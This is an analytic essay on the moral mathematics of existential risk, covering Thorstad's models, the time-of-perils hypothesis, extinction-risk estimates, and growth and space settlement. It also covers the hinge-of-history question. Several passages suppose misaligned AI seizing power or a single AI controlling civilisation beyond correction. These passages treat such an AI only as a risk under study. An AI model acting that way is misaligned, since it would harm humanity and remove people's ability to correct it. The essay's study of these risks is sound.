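Human extinction in the year 1000 would have been just as irreversible as extinction today, and it would have prevented nearly the same number of lives. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of people in the Earth's future is 10^16. Extinction in 1000 would have prevented all of those lives, plus the tens of billions of people born since, a loss less than one part in 100,000 larger than that from extinction today. Extinction in the year 3000 would remove ten fewer centuries out of ten million, so the loss would be one part in a million smaller.

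If only irreversibility and lost lives mattered, the Middle Ages would therefore have been slightly more critical than our own time. If the present is special, it must be for another reason, such as how likely extinction is now or how much people can do to prevent it. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at only about one in 10,000 per century, and people in the year 1000 could do almost nothing about it.

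The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk today can weaken the argument. He grants the total view and the aim of maximising expected value, and asks how much good it would do to make extinction less likely this century.

### If the danger never ends

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

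*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth 999*v* at a risk of 0.1 percent but only 4*v* at 20 percent, even though the model sets no limit on how long humanity could last.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are. Humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*. Survival gives us this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Those add up to *v*/*r*, so the gain is

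*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also a future that will probably be shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. People in any later century would gain the same by halving their own risk, so in this model no century is special.

When the reduction is measured in percentage points, each point is worth less if the risk is higher. One point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* if the risk is 2 percent but only 0.05*v* if it is 20 percent. People who stress how dangerous our time is may therefore weaken their case for acting, unless they also expect the danger to pass.

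A fraction of a century's value can still be large. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 80 billion years. But the gain can never exceed the value of one century, so very small reductions are no longer worth much. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would save less than one year of life in expectation, and Thorstad thinks that lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

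### Growth and lasting protection

The model treats all centuries as equally valuable, but later ones might have more people with better lives. *High risk, low reward* also considers what happens if a century's value rises in proportion to how many centuries away it is, or to the square or cube of that number. Cubic growth could happen if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

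| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth makes the reduction more valuable in every column, but much more so when the risk is low. At 20 percent risk per century, humanity has only about a 1 percent chance of lasting 20 centuries, so it will probably die out before the later, most valuable ones. The growth also has to start soon to make much difference. If cubic growth began after 50 centuries, it would add less than 0.001*v* to the value of the reduction at 20 percent risk.

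If the value of a century instead grew exponentially, by 25 percent every century forever, the expected value of the future would be infinite even at 20 percent risk per century. Thorstad finds such growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Being a million times richer than someone else also doesn't make a person a million times better off.

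People today could perhaps also make later centuries safer. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries would add the value of ten centuries, because humanity would then face the same prospects as it does now. Permanently cutting a risk of 20 percent per century by a tenth would add only 0.56*v*. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2 percent, would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 49*v*. That gain is large but not astronomical, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now could protect people millions of years later.

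### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls to a low level *s* for good. By the same reasoning as before, a safe future is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. To reach it, humanity has to survive this century and the other *N* − 1 dangerous ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

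*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain from the dangerous centuries, and this gain can't exceed *fv*. The rest is the gain from making humanity more likely to reach safety. The next table gives the total for a 10 percent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
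|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(One sentence in the draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160*v* for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula and the draft's own table give 16*v*.)

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. Either will probably live a long and happy life if they survive that period. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

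The model also shows what would make our century stand out. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 8*v* now. In the next century it would be worth 10*v*, since people would then be closer to safety. A whole point would also be worth 10*v* in any of the safe centuries, but they would have only a tenth of a point to remove. Our century therefore matters more than the safe ones because it has more risk to reduce, not because more is at stake. By the same measure, the last dangerous century matters most, and that may not be ours. (Whether this is a reason to save resources for later is a separate question.)

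### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to published estimates. He says they often confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time, leave out the other dangers humanity faces, and assume that the population will be nearly as large as possible.

Bostrom valued a one-in-100-million reduction in existential risk at 100 million lives. That is correct if the reduction applies to *cumulative* risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point in the next billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries requires a per-century risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, which is slightly off by his own formula.) That is about 100,000 times lower than 20 percent. Suppose instead that people reduce only this century's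 risk by one in 100 million, and that the risk is otherwise 20 percent in every century. With a billion lives in each century, the reduction is worth

10^-8 ÷ 0.2 × 10^9 = 50 lives.

Bostrom's figure would still be right if surviving this century almost guaranteed surviving the rest of the billion years. The difference between 50 lives and 100 million therefore comes from how the risk changes later, which no single generation controls. Thorstad points out that if our generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

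Background risk matters even if people can permanently reduce one danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1 percent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. In one of their three models, the probability of a biological catastrophe is between 0.005 and 0.014 percent per century. Thorstad used that estimate to recalculate the cost per year of life if other dangers could also end humanity.

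| Total risk per century | Programme works in every century | Programme works only this century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, no other dangers | $18 to $50 | – |
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Many governments would pay tens of thousands of dollars for the same benefit, so most of these figures could still justify public spending. The programme looks much more cost-effective if the biological risk is larger. If that risk is 2 percent per century and the total risk is 20 percent, the programme saves a year of life for $250 even if it works only this century. A higher estimate of a particular risk can therefore strengthen the case for working on it, but higher estimates of the other risks weaken that case.

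Thorstad illustrates why population matters with the decline that Geruso and Spears project, and also considers a much more hopeful future in which people settle space. Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* deliberately leans towards empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, but in its model people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. Under those assumptions, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same sum for global health if the risk is below 1.34 percent per century.

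Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each new planet and move on only when it became crowded. If that takes 1,000 years and the next star is five light-years away, people spread at only 0.5 percent of the speed of light. Existential risk then has to be below about 0.145 percent per century for spending on reducing it to do more good than spending on global health. At the level of risk where the two were equally good under faster expansion, global health now does 500 times as much good.

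### How sure would we have to be?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections are far too small. Suppose there's a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to almost nothing, and a 10 percent chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, no other destroys us before then. Preventing that catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain to follow. Similarly, a 1 percent chance that people will want to create as many happy lives as possible reduces the expected number of lives only from Bostrom's 10^52 to 10^50.

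We can test this reply in Thorstad's own model. Suppose I'm 99 percent confident that the risk will stay at 20 percent forever, and 1 percent confident that it will fall to one in ten million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20 percent, and about 160,000*v* if it falls. The expected gain is therefore about 1,600*v*, almost all of it from the 1 percent chance that the risk falls.

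Bentham's Bulldog is right that Thorstad's models can't defeat the astronomical value thesis unless we are nearly certain that the danger will last. The figure of 1 percent is invented, but it is too large to dismiss the way we might dismiss odds of one in a trillion. Still, this reply makes the argument depend on the chance that the risk will fall. A commenter on the post adds that the argument now requires a technology that can remove nearly all other risks, and people who use it well and go on to create a very large population. Someone who doubts that such a technology is possible might accept that extinction is irreversible and would prevent an enormous number of lives, yet see little reason to put preventing it above other causes.

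The blogger also argues that the future could be enormously valuable even if it were short. A space civilisation that destroyed itself after 10,000 years might first create vast numbers of happy digital minds. The argument then depends on how soon those minds could exist. Even at nearly the speed of light, people would need some 700 centuries to reach the far side of the Milky Way, and at a risk of 20 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long is less than one in 10^67. But Greaves and MacAskill have estimated that the solar system could support 10^19 lives per century. If people could reach that number in the next century, the expected number of future lives would be astronomical even if the risk stayed at 20 percent.

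That would give people now a very strong reason to prevent extinction, but it wouldn't make this century unique. People in the next century would gain even more by cutting their own risk by the same fraction, since they would already have reached the period with 10^19 lives per century.

### Other paths for the risk

*How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets both the risk and the value of the world vary from year to year, so the risk need not stay constant or suddenly drop. It covers 20 combinations of risk and value, including a risk that gradually declines. Reducing the risk has a finite expected value in all of them. One condition for this is that the risk never falls all the way towards zero.

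A small change to that condition can have a huge effect on the value of the future. If a 20 percent risk halved every century for ever, humanity would have about a 65 percent chance of never dying out (ignoring the eventual end of the universe), and its future would have infinite expected value. If the risk stopped falling at about 0.1 percent, the future would be worth roughly 650*v*. We could not now tell from experience which of these paths we are on, since they would look the same for several centuries.

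The danger might also return. Muñoz Morán calls periods of unusually high risk "great filters", and treats the time of perils as the special case in which there is only one. Suppose two centuries at 20 percent risk each recurred every 100 centuries, with no risk in between. Humanity would last about 178 more centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 4.5*v*. So even long periods without risk don't make the gain astronomical if the danger keeps returning.

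Much also depends on how long a reduction in risk lasts. A law might last only until the next election, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. The full technical version, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives an example in which people halve the risk for five years. Without their efforts, the risk is 0.22 percent a year for a century, which adds up to 20 percent, and 0.01 percent a year after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for those five years is worth 28.6 years of the world's present value. With 8 billion people, that is about 230 billion years of life. According to the forum post *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Muñoz Morán suggests that such effects are unlikely to last more than 50 years.

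Owen Murphy's forum post *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling* examines protection that slowly weakens. If its effect shrinks by 1 percent every century, half the effect remains after about 6,900 years. Even this slow decline reduces the value of the protection by 80 to 97 percent in Murphy's graphs, because the original calculation assumed it would work at full strength for more than a million years.

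Murphy also shows that the starting level of risk can matter more than the size of the reduction. Permanently lowering the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percent per century adds 500 centuries to humanity's expected future. Lowering it from 1.2 to 0.2 percent removes ten times as much risk but adds only 417.

In the comments, one reader objects that doubtful assumptions justify discounting the result but not dismissing it. Another defends Thorstad, saying he aims to show that simple changes transform the results, not to predict the future. Both have a point. We shouldn't treat a constant 20 percent risk as a forecast, but Bostrom's totals also depend on assumptions about the future.

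The models also assume that the future will be good. Kruus finds in *Axiological Cluelessness* that if we are ignorant enough about whether it will be, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

### Eighteen premises

According to Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023), the most influential version of the time of perils hypothesis holds that the greatest danger now comes from powerful AI systems that don't share human goals, and that *aligned* AI, meaning AI that does share them, could end this danger and nearly all the others. Bernard lists 18 premises that someone might need in order to conclude that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable.

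- Six concern the danger now. For example, developers will deploy some AI systems that seek power, and other disasters won't wipe us out before aligned AI arrives.
- Five concern how the danger ends. Aligned AI must be able to deal with the other risks, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall into the hands of people who would misuse it, and there must be no unknown dangers that it can't handle.
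- Five concern the value of the future, including whether animals and digital minds will have lives that aren't too bad, and whether humanity will meet aliens.
- Two are moral. The value of lives must add up, and later lives must not count for much less than present ones.

Each premise could be false without the future being strange or terrible. AI might make people richer but not much safer, or humanity might survive this dangerous period and die out in a later one.

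If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about one in 260,000, and at 90 percent each, 15 percent. Small differences in confidence about each premise therefore change the result greatly.

Bernard warns against taking such figures literally. The premises are probably correlated, since an AI system that could remove most other risks would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI. Some premises may be unnecessary, and humanity may be able to escape the danger without AI, which would raise the overall chance. Bernard still thinks low confidence in this version of the hypothesis is reasonable, and says that anyone who relies on it alone must be willing to act on probabilities below 1 percent.

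## Is the danger high now, and will it fall?

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall and stay low. These two claims need separate evidence, since the risk could be high this century and even higher in every later one.

### What humanity's survival shows

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural disasters often destroyed species like ours. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to set an upper bound on the total extinction risk from nature, including dangers nobody has thought of. It assumes that the risk *μ* is the same every year, so the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*).

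With an annual extinction risk of one in 14,000, humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Both limits are lower if the record starts earlier.

| Record of survival | Annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of lasting so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
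|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a more recently discovered fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

One in 870,000 a year comes to about one in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several models to test whether luck could explain humanity's long survival. Only species that survive long enough to develop science can study their own history, so if science takes a very long time, any species that looks back will find a long record, however dangerous nature is. When science could arise by chance in any year, correcting for this bias less than doubled their upper limits on natural extinction risk. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so early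 and would find a short record. Our long record would be no evidence of low risk only if science had to take almost exactly as long as it did. They doubt this, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The extinction rates of other mammals are also consistent with their limits.

We can learn very little from this method about dangers our ancestors never faced. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long shows only that the annual risk of extinction from them is probably below 2.8 percent, a limit that would allow a risk of about 94 percent per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, and one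 nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, over four times their most cautious limit on annual natural risk.

People can also make natural hazards worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and travellers can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. A low natural risk means that if the danger is high now, most of it comes from us, but it doesn't show that the danger is high.

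### Estimates for the coming century

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the probability of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. He rated AI that doesn't share human goals as the largest risk, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in 30 and climate change one in 1,000. Ord said he meant these figures to show the right order of magnitude. They cover outcomes such as permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

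*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence but gives no overall estimate of the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, although one team of climate modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. He finds a combination of disasters more plausible, but still considers total extinction "a very high bar". He suspects that the greatest direct risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet.

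The following estimates are hard to compare, because people answered different questions.

| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 19% (median) |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe in the coming century from any cause | About 17% |
| 2,778 authors of AI research, in a survey published in 2024 | Extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI | 38 to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance |
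| Nicholas Stern, in his review of climate economics | Extinction from any cause | 0.1% a year, or about 10% per century |
| The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, criticising Stern's figure | Extinction from any cause | At most a tenth of Stern's figure |

The share in the AI survey depends on the question's wording, and about half or more of the respondents gave a chance below 10 percent. They answered before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably take such catastrophes more seriously than most people do.

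For some hazards, the estimates differ by far more than the table shows. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 200 times as high as the range that Millett and Snyder-Beattie got from one of their models. ÓhÉigeartaigh says it is reasonable to regard Ord's numbers as partly guesswork, and this is also true of the other surveys. We have good reason to think that the risk is now well above its natural level, but not to prefer an estimate of 20 percent to one of 2 percent.

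### Will people become wiser?

If powerful new technology has made our time dangerous, more powerful technology could make later times even more dangerous. *High risk, low reward* therefore asks for a positive reason to expect the danger to fall, and considers three possible reasons.

The first comes from Sagan, who thought we were in danger because we had become powerful without becoming correspondingly wise. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could gain virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people stayed much the same. Bostrom suggests that an optimist might expect prejudice to decline and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

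Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such growth should come soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. A fall from 20 percent to 0.1 percent per century would be a 200-fold reduction. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to act for all humanity, it would protect 20 times as many people, so reducing the risk would become at most 20 times as important to it. Voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are, which limits how patient it can become.

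Thorstad's figure of 20 measures only how much a country would care about the risk, though. A united world would also have no rivals to arm against, and might not need nuclear weapons. The world has already cut its nuclear warheads from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. But that is still enough for a catastrophe, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that tensions between nuclear powers have been rising. Humanity might become wise enough to be safe, but nobody has given much reason to expect it within a few centuries.

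### Will richer societies buy more safety?

Economists argue that as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption does less for them, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising as countries industrialise and falling once they can afford to clean up. They call the hump-shaped graph an *environmental Kuznets curve*.

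*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models an economy with one sector that produces consumption goods and another that produces safety. Consumption raises the risk of existential catastrophe, and safety lowers it. If society divides its workers and scientists between the two sectors in the best way, the risk can rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero. But in the model, catastrophe may be unavoidable if the risk grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns.

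*High risk, low reward* ranks this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the most feared dangers come from technology, not consumption. A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, takes up this criticism by letting technology raise the risk directly. The risk in a given year is

*k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

Here *A* is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, *x* is the fraction of this that they consume, and *k* is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for precautions or by banning dangerous methods of production. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles *A* and people go on consuming the same fraction of it, the risk doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and put the whole gain into safety, *x* halves and the risk falls to 2 × 1/4 = 1/2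 of its former level.

Whether people will make such sacrifices depends on a number *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1.5, someone who is four times as rich loses half as much wellbeing by giving up 1 percent of consumption. As people grow richer, they therefore lose less wellbeing by making sacrifices for safety, and the risk eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. If *γ* is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that *γ* is above 1.

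In their example, the annual risk is about 0.1 percent today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent of its level each year, so it takes some 170 years to halve and over 1,100 years to fall a hundredfold. Humanity can therefore have good odds of surviving even a long dangerous period, provided that the risk keeps falling.

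The example also shows why technological stagnation wouldn't be safe. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. In the abstract of a new version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk is typically positive and may be high.

All this assumes that safety measures can keep up. If *β* were no greater than *α*, even putting all the gains from new technology into safety would not lower the risk, and nobody knows how these numbers compare for engineered pathogens. Some safety technology is itself dangerous. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of asteroid deflection, which could protect the Earth but also let someone steer an asteroid towards it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under advanced AI, faster growth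 raises the probability of extinction if the AI running the world does nothing about existential risks.

The models also have a single planner who chooses the best policy for everyone. This planner needn't care much about distant generations, since the example discounts the future by 2 percent a year. But when a real government pays for safety, the rest of the world benefits too, so each government would prefer that others pay. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives this as one reason markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. Another reason it gives is that much of the benefit goes to future generations. A comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

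According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem consistent with the prediction that richer societies put more weight on safety. This makes it plausible that growing wealth will reduce the dangers a country can control within its own borders. The argument is weaker for arms races, because greater wealth also buys more weapons.

### Would settling other planets make us safe?

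Parfit expected space settlement to end the critical period, since no single disaster could then kill everyone. Sagan likewise thought every civilisation would have to become spacefaring to survive.

A second self-sufficient planet would greatly reduce the risk of extinction from natural disasters. If each planet has an independent one-in-10,000 risk of destruction per century, the chance that both are destroyed in the same century is one in 100 million. But on Ord's figures, natural disasters make up very little of the danger. Removing them entirely would lower his estimate of the total risk from about 16.67 to 16.66 percent.

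The other dangers can spread from planet to planet. *High risk, low reward* asks whether a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. Terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth might also be able to send their pathogen to Mars. Suppose each planet has a 20 percent risk of being destroyed per century, and nine in ten of the disasters that could destroy one would also destroy the other. The chance of losing both in a century is still about 18 percent.

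Greater distances would help more. The astronomer Milan Ćirković notes that if nothing travels faster than light, settlements many light years apart may have years to prepare for a threat that arises in one of them. But people will need many millennia to spread that far, and at a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has about an 11 percent chance of surviving even one millennium. Some writers also fear that settling space would increase the danger by leading to military conflict. Settlement might protect humanity in the distant future, but it can hardly end the present danger.

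### Could AI manage the other dangers?

Thorstad mentions one more argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too large for a single paper. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Such a system wouldn't depend on voters becoming more patient or governments learning to cooperate, and it might act within decades.

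McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligent AI would itself be a significant danger but could reduce most other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. Delaying it would give people more time to make it safe but leave them exposed to the other dangers for longer. If, for illustration, those other dangers add up to a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers the total risk only if the extra safety work cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

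Ord estimates that AI is also the greatest danger, so using it to end the time of perils would mean first surviving the largest risk of that period. The protection would then have to last. If rival AI systems remained, they might start an arms race. If one system controlled everything, nobody could correct a mistake in its goals, and bad values might become permanent. AI is the only one of the four proposals that could plausibly bring a very large drop in risk soon, but it requires the most to go right.

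### Dangers we face once and dangers that keep returning

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that doubts about all four proposals don't show that the danger will stay as it is, because some dangers end without anyone removing them.

The post distinguishes *state risks*, which last as long as a situation does, from *transition risks*, which come with passing from one situation to another. Nuclear war is a state risk, since it could happen in any year in which countries have the weapons. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, since it might kill everyone, but the danger may be over if humanity gets through it. If humanity faced a 10 percent risk of extinction only once, it would have a 90 percent chance of surviving that risk for good. If the same risk returned every century, humanity would have a 35 percent chance of lasting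 ten centuries and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a hundred.

A feared danger may also turn out not to exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, for example, people don't run that risk again each century, because there is "only one trial", as the economist Talbot Page put it.

Uncertainty about the level of risk has a similar effect. Suppose that Stern's 0.1 percent a year and a figure ten times lower are equally likely to be right. Humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years on Stern's figure and a 37 percent chance on the lower one, so the overall chance is about 18 percent. Someone who averaged the two annual risks and treated the result as certain would get only 0.4 percent. Thorstad's simplest model treats the risk as known and constant, so it understates the chance of a long future for someone who is unsure of the risk.

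However, humanity may have many transitions ahead. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys whoever draws it. If each century brings a new invention with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, this amounts to a constant risk of 10 percent per century. So even if each risk is temporary, the danger will fall for good only if few dangerous inventions remain or people get better at handling them.

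The post estimates a 5 or 10 percent chance that something, perhaps a benign AI or space settlement, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called the figure a subjective judgement and said 0.5 percent would be too low.

### How small a chance is enough?

Like Bentham's Bulldog, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of a time of perils is enough to make the stakes high. He adds that only an equally credible possibility in the other direction could offset that chance. He therefore objects when Thorstad calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" and treats the matter as settled.

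Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this reasoning the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks its users defend an implausible claim by assigning it a modest probability without offering new evidence, which people can do for almost any claim. He imagines a future dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. High stakes alone don't justify giving that scenario a 1 percent chance.

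In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that such dystopias are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, using numbers that were only illustrative. He added that, as far as he remembered, the paper he was criticising had not argued that the probability was negligible. His reply is fair, but it does not establish what the probability is.

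Thorstad's more important point is that it matters which version of the hypothesis we mean. The versions behind the largest estimates of value imply that the risk is now 10 to 20 percent per century, that it will become 10,000 or 100,000 times lower within a few centuries, and that it will stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doubts that this combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, and finds it no more obvious that it deserves one in 10^15.

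How far the risk falls makes a great difference in his own model, where *v* is the value of one century. As in the earlier example, a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to one in ten million after two centuries adds about 1,600*v* to the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. A 1 percent chance that it falls only to 0.1 percent adds 0.16*v*. If the risk never falls, the cut is worth 0.1*v*. The chance of the larger fall would have to be below about one in 1.6 million to add less than that.

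Thorstad also warns against making the same move repeatedly. Someone might give a 1 percent chance to lasting safety, another 1 percent to an enormous future population, and another to the moral theory that makes that population matter so much. If these claims are independent, the chance that all three are right is one in a million. After a dozen such steps, it would be one in 10^24, which is below most of the thresholds at which some philosophers would start ignoring a probability.

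Thorstad is right that permanent safety needs its own argument, and the four proposals offer little evidence about the next million years. But one in 10^15 seems much too confident, since the risk could fall in several ways and people have already reduced some dangers. It is fairly plausible that the risk will fall tenfold or a hundredfold and sometimes rise again. But that would add far less to the value of preventing extinction now than a nearly complete and permanent fall, which is much less plausible.

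## Is now the best time to act against the danger?

A donor who thinks existential risk is high now, and hopes it will fall, still has to decide when to spend her money. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill adds that if this return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the savings' share of that economy also grows sevenfold. And if humanity might last a billion years, a 200-year delay gives up only a five-millionth of that time. So anyone who cares mainly about the far future needs a reason to act now rather than wait.

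One good reason to act now would be that a dollar does far more good today than it will later. MacAskill defines the *influentialness* of a time as the expected good that someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. By investing, he means saving money or using one's time to bring in more people who want to do good impartially.

A time can be dangerous without being influential. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape humanity's whole future. Giving him more resources would have achieved nothing, because he could not have known he had that chance. Our time could be like that if we know too little about the dangers we face.

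Suppose the best use of a grant today is worth 1 unit. If someone in the future is equally likely to find a use worth 2 units or one worth 0.5, passing the grant on is worth 1.25 units on average, and the donor should wait. If the chance of finding the better use is only 10 percent, passing it on is worth 0.65 units, and she should spend the grant now. These figures leave out investment growth. If the money would grow 17,000-fold before being spent, today's opportunities may have to be thousands of times better than later ones to justify spending now, though the required difference would be smaller if large sums are harder to spend well.

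Parfit's version of the hinge of history hypothesis covered the next few centuries, but if the best moment to act is a century away, that's a reason to save resources for later. MacAskill therefore tests a more demanding version, in which we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill begins with what we should believe before we look at any evidence about our own time. He relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that a person should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so someone there who knows nothing else should put her chance of being one of its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is

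10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^-18,

or one in a million trillion. That is about as likely as dealing a royal flush from a shuffled pack three times in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, the chance is still one in 100 million.

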